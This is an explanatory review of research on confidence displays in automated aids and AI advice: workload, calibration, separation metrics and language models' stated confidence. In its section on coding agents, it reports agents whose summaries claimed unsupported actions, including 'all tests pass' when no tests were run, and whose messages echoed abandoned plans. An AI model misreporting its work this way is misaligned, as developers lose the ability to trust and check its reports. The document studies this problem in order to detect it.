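Robot operators with a health bar did slightly worse on their other task, and drivers disliked having to keep checking the heartbeat display. A confidence display takes some attention, but it can also save attention if it spares people from checking advice that doesn't need checking.

Suppose the water operator receives 30 reports an hour. Reading a confidence value takes 1.5 seconds, and checking a report against the flow meters takes 20 seconds. An operator who used to check every report spent 600 seconds an hour on checks. If the operator can use the values to check only half of the reports, the total falls to 345 seconds, with 300 spent on checks and 45 on reading the values. An operator who used to accept every report spent no time on checks, so the same display takes 345 seconds an hour from other work.

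A confidence display can therefore add to an operator's work in three separate ways: it takes time to read, it can prompt extra checking, and it can take attention from other tasks. Reading always adds a little work, but the display can either increase or reduce checking. The effect on other tasks also depends on timing, because an operator who looks away for two seconds at the wrong moment can miss a fault, while twenty seconds away from a quiet screen may do no harm.

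### What can each measure miss?

Researchers have several ways to measure workload, and each can overlook a real cost.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a second task | Whether the display takes attention from other work | Extra effort that keeps both tasks going |
| Workload ratings | How hard the work felt | Short peaks, and shifts of attention that people don't notice |
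| Decision time | How long people spend on each piece of advice | Whether a quick decision was efficient or careless |
| Eye movements | How often and how long people look at the display | Whether they took in what they saw |
| Cross-checking rate | How often people open the underlying information | Checks of information that is always in view |

A second task can also be too easy or too hard to show whether a confidence display takes attention from other work. Suppose an operator has 10 seconds of attention to spare in each minute, the display uses 2 of them, and the operator must also watch another panel for a fault. If noticing the fault takes 3 seconds, the operator will notice it with or without the display (a ceiling effect). If it takes 15 seconds, the operator will miss it either way (a floor effect). The display would change the result only if noticing the fault took between 8 and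 10 seconds. The icing experiment had a floor effect, because every pilot missed the equipment failures.

Different measures can also lead to different conclusions in the same experiment. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, gave 65 engineering students a newer version of the steering, fuel and gauge tasks from the complacency experiments. Four of the five groups had a red light that warned of gauge malfunctions but missed 5, 4, 2 or 1 of every 16, depending on the group, so its reliability ranged from 68.75% to 93.75%. The fifth group had no alarm. The students worked for three ten-minute blocks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

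Students with the two most reliable alarms spent a small and steady share of their time looking at the gauges. Those with the least reliable alarm looked at the gauges more and more, almost as if they had no alarm, and looked less at the steering task. Workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the alarms. The only significant change was a fall in the average rating from 53.5 to 48.0 over the three blocks. Each student had used only one alarm and had nothing to compare it with, which may be why the ratings did not reflect the difference that the eye tracker recorded.

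Onnasch and colleagues conclude that the least reliable alarm also hurt steering, but the evidence for this is weaker. The group using that alarm steered unusually well in the first block and then got a little worse while the others improved. By the last block, all five groups had similar steering errors. With only 13 students in each group, the early lead may have been luck.

This experiment varied the alarm's reliability but did not display it, so it is more informative about the measures than about confidence displays. With ratings alone, it would be easy to conclude that a display adds no work when people are in fact looking away from their other tasks.

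### How long does it take to read a confidence value?

Before the drug-plan experiment described earlier, Price ran an experiment on how long people take to read confidence displays. It included 11 displays: a number alone, and a bar, pie chart, colored patch, verbal scale and drawn face, each shown with and without the number. Every 30 to 40 seconds, one of these appeared on the screen showing 25%, 50% or 75% confidence, and participants pressed a key to report the level. They first did only this task, then did it while playing a game similar to Tetris, in which they lined up blocks of the same color. Price analyzed results from 29 people.

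With nothing else to do, people were fastest with a bar that included a number (1.03 seconds) and slowest with a colored patch without one (1.52 seconds). A plain number took 1.12 seconds. The game slowed people down more with some displays than with others.

| Display | Reading time alone | Reading time during the game |
|---|---|---|
| Pie chart with number | 1.09 s | 1.60 s |
| Face without number | 1.40 s | 1.90 s |
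| Pie chart without number | 1.32 s | 1.98 s |
| Verbal scale with number | 1.06 s | 2.01 s |

The verbal scale was among the fastest displays in the quiet condition, but during the game it was significantly slower than the pie chart with a number. A designer who tested displays only on people with no other task could therefore choose one that is slower when operators are busy.

People also made more mistakes during the game. Without it, they identified the plain number correctly almost every time. Accuracy fell significantly during the game for eight of the 11 displays, and people got only about four out of six right with a bar that had no number, even though it had just three possible values. The published averages for some displays differ between passages, so small differences in accuracy between formats don't mean much.

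The practical differences in reading time are also small. During the game, the pie chart with a number took about 0.4 seconds less to read than the verbal scale. For the water operator with 30 reports an hour, that saves about 12 seconds an hour, less than a single check takes. A display's effect on how many checks the operator makes is likely to matter far more than how quickly the operator can read it.

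The experiment can't show how much the displays interfered with other work. Price told participants to put the game first and read the displays with whatever attention they had left, and used their game scores only to confirm that they were playing seriously. The reading times therefore show how the game affected reading. Measuring how the displays affected play would require comparing scores for the same game with and without them.

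### Does time saved on checks help the other task?

People tend to check most when they are least sure. According to Schuler, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found that people checked alarms most often when about 30% of them were genuine, and less often when the share was higher or lower. A display that mostly shows intermediate confidence values may therefore prompt a lot of checking, while one that sorts advice into clearly good and clearly bad should reduce it.

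Likelihood alarms, which have several levels, are meant to do this kind of sorting. Suppose a simple alarm sounds 100 times and half the alarms are genuine. A cautious operator checks all 100. If a likelihood alarm marks 40 of them as 90% likely to be genuine, the operator can act on those at once and check only the other 60. Skipping 40 checks at five seconds each frees 200 seconds for other work.

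In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey tested whether people benefit in this way when they have a second task. They compared simple alarms with likelihood alarms, with and without the option of checking the raw data. People with likelihood alarms did better both at responding to alerts and at the second task. The option to check improved responses to both kinds of alarm, but made people worse at the second task only when they had the simple alarm. This is the best evidence that information about likelihood can reduce the total work, because people improved on both tasks rather than trading one for the other.

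The option to check is still worth having. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) notes that checking can stop people from ignoring alarms after too many false ones. But even a likelihood alarm will save little time if checks are slow or most alerts fall into the uncertain level.

In the case Schuler studied, people learned how reliable the aid was beforehand and had no display to read during the task, so reading added almost no work. One analysis reused data from the drone experiment by Du and colleagues, in which the tracking task was to keep the drones level. The table shows the second half of the session with the less reliable aid. When this aid stayed silent, there was no threat 92% of the time.

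| What people learned about the aid | Silences checked | Alarms checked | Tracking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often alarms and silences were right | 14% | 74% | 175 |
| Overall reliability only | 49% | 68% | 164 |
| Share of threats caught and of harmless scenes left unflagged | 64% | 65% | 154 |

People who knew how often the aid's silence was right mostly stopped checking it, and they had the best tracking scores. People who knew the share of threats caught checked silence the most, and they would have had to calculate how far they could trust it. Across both versions of the aid, the type of information had a barely significant effect on tracking (p = 0.046).

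Fewer checks may not fully explain the best scores. The groups in the top two rows both spent 91% of their time on the tracking screen, so the group with the best scores did not have noticeably more time to track. Its members may have been interrupted less often, or they may have been better at tracking.

Schuler's experiment with 78 students, described earlier, also measured tracking. In the last quarter of the session, people who knew the aid's predictive values checked 40% of alarms and 42% of silences, compared with 43% and 53% for people who had no advance information. Average tracking scores were 192 for the informed group and 189 for the other. Neither the checking rates nor the tracking scores differed significantly between the groups.

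The information may still have affected tracking. Individual scores varied by about 50 points, and each group had 26 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 27 points either way. The true effect could be anything from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of about 31, or roughly 13% worse to 16% better. A smaller sample makes a real loss harder to detect, so if "no significant difference" counted as proof of no loss, experimenters hoping for that result could make it more likely by testing fewer people.

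One measure, the share of time spent on the tracking screen, also had little room to improve. People without information already spent 87% of their time there in the first quarter and 92% by the end. The information could have added only a few points to this share, however much checking it saved.

### Showing confidence only when it is needed

Some designers show confidence only at certain moments so that operators have less to read. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, a 2025 study, cites the workload of continual monitoring as one reason for the wide interest in such designs. People may also stop noticing a value that is always displayed.

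Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a design that acts only after a mistake. People flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to let the drone look for potholes or to inspect a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, while people were right more than 80% of the time in both. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

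People should have taken over the inspections when the weather turned bad. In four of the five groups, anyone who chose the drone at least twice in three checkpoints received a cue: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea." The fifth group had only the indicator.

With the indicator alone, people inspected 15% of the photographs themselves in good weather and 22% in bad weather, not a significant change. With the written warning, the share rose from 17% to 63%. In bad weather, the group with the warning was better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them (d′ of 0.92, compared with 0.38 for the indicator alone). Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 60%, although accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. The other cues had smaller effects.

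Okamura and Yamada see this as evidence that people can ignore a constant display. That may be true, but everyone in the experiment had the indicator, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have behaved without it. The written warning also drew attention to the reliability value and told people that they had probably made the wrong choice. The system could tell them this only because the experimenters had arranged for people to be better than the drone in bad weather. A system in real use would have to estimate how good its operator is.

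The warning also did not reduce the total work. Okamura and Yamada expected a manual inspection to take about 15 seconds and an automatic one about 10. For every 100 checkpoints in bad weather, the group with the written warning did about 41 more manual inspections than the group without a cue, which would add about three and a half minutes. That time was probably well spent, but the cue saved reading time at most. The experiment did not measure workload or include a second task. It also excluded 78 of the 194 people who started, because they flew off the route and ran out of time, and these may have been the people with the least attention to spare.

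Intervening only after a mistake is also too late to prevent it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to intervene earlier. For each of 60 images of distorted letters and digits, participants chose whether to read the characters themselves or leave them to an AI system. Before each choice, a program predicted how likely the person was to use the AI with and without seeing its confidence. It displayed the confidence only if this was predicted to bring the person's likelihood of using the AI sufficiently closer to the AI's chance of success.

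In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of being right. The program predicted that the person would use the AI 66% of the time if shown its confidence and 35% of the time otherwise. Showing the confidence would shrink the gap between the AI's chance of being right and the person's predicted use of it from 50 percentage points to about 20, so the program showed it. If someone had just watched the AI succeed on several similar images, showing the confidence would have little effect on their use of the AI, and the program could leave it out.

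The 52 people tested chose about as well with few confidence values as with many. An earlier group of 151 people, who received values at random, made worse choices as the values became rarer. This suggests that a program can leave out many confidence values without harming decisions, although people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The experiment did not measure workload, so it doesn't show that seeing fewer values reduced people's work. Someone who never knows when a value will appear might even spend time looking for it.

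The program also made mistakes. One person used the AI for three images in a row, and it failed each time with no confidence value shown. The program still predicted a 96% chance that this person would use the AI for the fifth image, but by then the person had given up on the AI. Part of the problem was that the experimenters had limited confidence values to about one image in five.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, adjusted how much information people saw according to their estimated trust and workload. People searched simulated buildings for gunmen with a robot that was right 70% of the time. Before each search, they chose between light armor, which was quick but led to a 20-second penalty if gunmen were present, and heavy armor, which was slower but safe. The robot gave its recommendation alone, with a bar showing the level of danger, or with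 the bar and seven thermal images.

When the display never changed, people made the best decisions with the thermal images, but they also took the longest. The adaptive versions fell between the fixed displays. One of them led to better but slower decisions than always showing the bar alone. So adapting the display gave designers more control over the trade-off between speed and accuracy, but did not remove it. When the designers gave equal weight to the seconds spent deciding and the seconds lost through poor choices of armor, the system never showed the images.

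The workload estimate was based entirely on response time. In the fitted model, people took about 0.7 seconds on average under low workload and about 3 seconds under high workload. But anyone who looks carefully at seven images will take more than a second, while someone who agrees without thinking can respond at once. The system would classify the careful person as overloaded and might take away the images they were using. Researchers would need a more direct measure of workload to tell whether the adaptive display made the task easier.

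### An experiment that could show no added workload

None of these experiments establishes that a confidence display improves error detection without adding workload. Wiczorek and Manzey came closest, but they used alarms rather than confidence values for each piece of advice. An experiment could test the claim for the water aid by having each operator work with and without confidence values, in a random order and with different reports each time. The operators would know the aid's overall reliability in both conditions.

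While handling the reports, the operators would also listen for their call sign among radio messages and press a button when they heard it. The researchers should adjust this task beforehand until operators without the display catch about 75% of the calls, so that the score has room to rise or fall. Paying a fixed amount for each call caught and each correct decision would discourage operators from neglecting one task to protect the other.

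The utility then has to decide, before anyone collects data, what loss would be too small to matter. Suppose it can accept a drop of less than 5 percentage points in calls caught. An ordinary statistical test starts from the assumption that the display has no effect, and weak data are not enough to reject it. In an equivalence test, researchers must instead reject the assumption that the display changes the score by at least 5 points. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change and check that all of it lies within 5 points of zero.

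The table gives three possible results, assuming that the effect of the display varies between operators with a standard deviation of 12 points.

| Operators | Average drop in calls caught | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 point | 4.5-point gain to 6.5-point drop | No significant difference | Does not rule out a cost that matters |
| 50 | 1 point | 1.8-point gain to 3.8-point drop | No significant difference | Rules it out |
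| 200 | 3 points | 1.6-point drop to 4.4-point drop | Significant difference | Rules it out |

With 15 operators, the experiment could not pass the equivalence test even if the average drop were exactly zero. With 50, it would have about an 80% chance of passing if the true drop were zero. If the true drop were 2 points, the researchers would need about 100 operators for the same chance. The last row shows a real drop that is too small to matter to the utility.

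The experiment also has to show that operators became better at telling correct reports from wrong ones, as measured by both the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. Counting checks and tracking eye movements would help explain the result. For example, if operators looked at the display for one minute an hour but spent four fewer minutes checking, the time saved would explain why their performance on the radio task did not drop.

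Researchers could check that the radio task is sensitive enough by adding a condition with a deliberately demanding display, perhaps one that requires operators to remember the last three confidence values. If operators still caught just as many calls, the radio task would be a poor measure of workload, and passing the equivalence test with the ordinary display would be little evidence that it adds no work.

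The number of operators needed depends heavily on how large a drop the utility can accept. If it could accept a drop of only 2 points instead of 5, the experiment would need about 300 operators instead of 50 to have the same chance of success with a display that causes no drop.

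## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong?

If the displayed confidence is too high, operators will skip checks they need, and if it is too low, they will waste time checking advice they could have accepted. Apart from Price's uncoupled aid, most experiments so far avoided this problem because the experimenters chose the confidence values and made the aid's accuracy match, whereas a designer has to estimate the values.

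### Where does a confidence value come from?

| Source of the value | What the water aid might use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the data | The share of sensors that are working properly | The aid can misinterpret good data |
| Probability from a model | The score a neural network gives to "burst main" | Networks often produce scores that are too high |
| Agreement among models | Four of five models report a burst | Models that learned from the same records can make the same mistake |
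| Past accuracy in similar cases | Eight of the last ten similar reports were right | The past cases may be few, out of date or similar in the wrong ways |

Marusich and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model that interprets it. A count of working sensors measures only the first. If engineers reroute a water main, every sensor may work while the aid interprets the readings using the old layout. Agreement among five models would not reveal the mistake if all five had learned the old layout.

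Overconfidence in neural networks is a well-known problem. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time.

### Calibrated on average but wrong in frost

Suppose the water utility finds out which of 1,000 reports were right. Two hundred of the 1,000 reports came during frost, when people leave taps running to keep their pipes from freezing and the extra demand looks like a burst.

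| Displayed confidence | Reports | Right overall | Right in mild weather | Right in frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 60% | 65% | 40% |
| 80% | 400 | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| 95% | 400 | 95% | 99% | 80% |

The aid is perfectly calibrated overall, but in frost it is overconfident at every confidence level. Its slight underconfidence in mild weather offsets this in the average.

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when reports are grouped by displayed confidence, weighted by group size. The error is zero for all 1,000 reports together and 18 percentage points for those in frost.

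With the costs used earlier (10 for a check that catches 80% of errors, and 100 for an uncaught error), operators should check any report with more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong, so they would accept a report displayed with 95% confidence. In frost, one in five of these reports is wrong, so accepting one costs an average of 20, compared with 14 for checking it.

### Calibration and separation

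An aid that always displays its overall accuracy as its confidence is calibrated, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such an aid gives correct and incorrect answers the same score. Operators also need separation, meaning higher confidence for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

AUROC, a common measure of separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better.

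The table compares three ways of displaying confidence for an aid that is right 90% of the time on half of its reports and 60% on the rest.

| Displayed confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every report | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| 90% on the better half, 60% on the rest | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| 99% on the better half, 85% on the rest | 17 points | 0.70 | 0.200 |

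The overconfident display has the worst Brier score, but a designer could fix it by relabeling "99%" as "90%" and "85%" as "60%". Operators might also learn to correct the values themselves, if they notice the error. Relabeling cannot help the display that always shows 75%.

### Do people notice?

Much recent work on AI advice starts from an experiment in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). They displayed confidence as the number of times out of ten that the AI was correct in similar cases. This improved trust calibration but did not make people's decisions more accurate. According to Nizri and colleagues' summary, one factor in whether accuracy improves is whether people know enough that the AI doesn't to make up for its errors.

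Later experimenters made the confidence values wrong on purpose. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People practiced on ten photographs without learning the answers, then judged 30 more. In a second experiment, another 126 people were told before practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and they received feedback during practice.

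| Average confidence | Advice adopted, no support | Gain in accuracy, no support | Advice adopted, with support | Gain in accuracy, with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without support, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized the problem. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. Overconfidence increased misuse, underconfidence increased disuse, and each lowered people's accuracy by about five points.

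With support, about three quarters of participants recognized the problem, but the experimenters had just told them about it. The feedback alone could hardly have revealed it, because over ten photographs an AI that is right 70% of the time gets only about one fewer right than an AI that is right 80% of the time.

The warning about overconfidence reduced misuse but increased disuse, so accuracy barely changed. People also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before. The warning's wording may have contributed to this, because it gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would conclude that it was right 60% of the time, which is worse than the 65% that people averaged alone. A more accurate warning might have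 done better.

People can learn to correct for wrong confidence values if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the more common color among moving dots. The colors were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help. After each of 50 trials, people got feedback on whether they had judged correctly. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, it rose from 62% to 88%. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of people did not learn the pattern.

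This task was unusually easy to learn because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more cleanly than it does in most real aids. The way the experimenters generated the confidence values implies that, even in the standard condition, an answer with 60% confidence was right about 96% of the time. People only had to find the confidence level above which the AI was nearly always right, and a perfect learner would have scored 97%.

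Without feedback, people may not learn whether an automated assistant is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a large language model. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant went on to persuade them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. The assistants displayed no confidence value, but a water operator who rarely hears what the crew found would face the same difficulty.

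Correcting the confidence values doesn't necessarily change what people do. Nizri and colleagues gave 150 people rain forecasts and 175 people predictions of whether borrowers would repay loans. Recalibration cut the calibration error to less than 1 point, from 9 for rain and 6 for loans, but didn't clearly change trust ratings or the correlation between predictions and decisions. Correlation is a poor test here, though, because recalibration mostly keeps the predictions in the same order. People whose decisions follow the displayed number will show a similar correlation either way, even if one set of numbers leads to better decisions.

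People tend to underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones. When Nizri and colleagues made the calibrated values more extreme to offset this, decisions followed the predictions more closely. They also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerated confidence improved people's accuracy. This benefit is plausible where people underuse good advice, as they did with the 93%-accurate aid in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, but exaggeration would do harm where people already accept too much advice.

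Overconfident advice can also affect how people judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's. People who were already overconfident, but less confident than the AI, became worse at judging their own accuracy. This made them less able to tell when to rely on themselves.

### Can a language model state its own confidence?

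A language model can give a confidence value when asked, but the value is generated text like the rest of its answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, but the confidence the models stated was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated values to match the internal information improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. This seems a little too strong, given the accuracy information found in their internal activity.

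ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give an average Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than this, while the two best scored 0.103. Companies have since released newer models, but newer models are not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, had the worst score at 0.367.

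The paper emphasizes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two best calibration scores are identical to three decimal places. The five poor calibration scores are better evidence that a capable model can state misleading confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that smaller models stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy on a harder test.

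Separation, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, seems harder to fix than calibration. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), relabeling reduced the calibration error of four models' stated confidence from 16–27 points to about 3 or less. But the AUROC, which measures separation, was only 0.53 to 0.60, little better than chance, and relabeling cannot raise it. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with well-calibrated confidence but poor separation could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would have to discard more than half of its valid answers.

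Asking a model for its confidence after it answers, rather than before, can help. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence stated afterward was generally more informative. For one model on mathematics questions, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79.

Most users of language models see no confidence value and have to judge an answer from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this, using 301 participants and three older models. Participants read the model's explanation of each answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the uncertainty expressed in the wording matched the model's internal probability,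 participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

### When the automation writes the evidence

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands on their own. They usually finish with a message describing what they did, and developers often judge the work from it. The message serves much the same purpose as a confidence display, except that the agent writes it.

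*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with automatic logs of what the agents did in 5,851 sessions recorded by real developers. On average, a message referred to about 9% of the logged actions. This figure mostly reflects how short the messages are. The paper matched each claim to at most one action, so a message with the typical four claims about the typical 59 actions could not score above 7%. A claim such as "updated the tests" would count as one action even if it accurately described ten edits.

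Claims with no support in the log are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63 of them. They chose the sample to cover different verdicts from an automated checker, so this proportion is not an estimate for agents' messages in general. The checker, also a language model, had accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, which is a reason to be cautious about using one model to verify another's work.

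The messages also resembled the agent's original plan more when the agent had departed from it. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, since a message can't match the plan better than the log does if the log contains every planned step in order. But this doesn't explain why the messages tended to favor the plan in the sessions where the agent departed from it most. A developer reading such a message could think the agent had done what it planned.

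### Correcting the confidence values

A designer can recalibrate an aid already in use by comparing its confidence with what happened. The simplest method, binning, groups past outputs by their original score and replaces each score with the share of that group that turned out right. Binning all 1,000 water reports together would change nothing, because the values are already correct on average. The utility would have to recalibrate separately for frost. But it has only 40 frost reports at the 60% level, so their measured accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

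Recalibration also depends on knowing which reports were right. If crews dig only where operators accept a report, the utility may never find out about the rejected ones. Operators who are good at spotting wrong reports will accept mostly the better low-confidence reports. The aid will then look underconfident, and recalibration will raise confidence values that were already correct.

Future cases may also differ from past ones. A model's assessment of its own accuracy gets worse on unfamiliar inputs, according to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. The aid could compare each case with its training data and display "unfamiliar conditions" instead of a percentage when the case differs too much. But if 20 of 1,000 reports are unfamiliar, and this check flags 18 of them along with 49 (5%) of the other 980, only 27% of its warnings are correct. The check would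 also miss frost reports with readings that look like an ordinary burst.

The display could also show past accuracy beside present confidence, such as "85%; right on 14 of the last 20 reports at this level". Operators may use this record, since Nizri and colleagues describe a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than its confidence in each prediction did. But lower trust may not reduce reliance enough. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and found that reliance did not always fall as much as trust after errors. This evidence is thin because only one of the six studies deliberately introduced AI errors.

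A short record is also easy to overinterpret. If the aid gets 14 of 20 reports right, that is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so it doesn't establish that the displayed 85% is too high. A record of 200 reports would narrow the margin to about six points either way, but might include months when the aid worked differently.

For a coding agent, the record has to come from the log, not the agent's own messages. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome the agent claims without a logged action that verifies it. A developer would then see a warning beside "all tests pass" if no tests had run, but would still have to judge whether any tests that did run were good enough.
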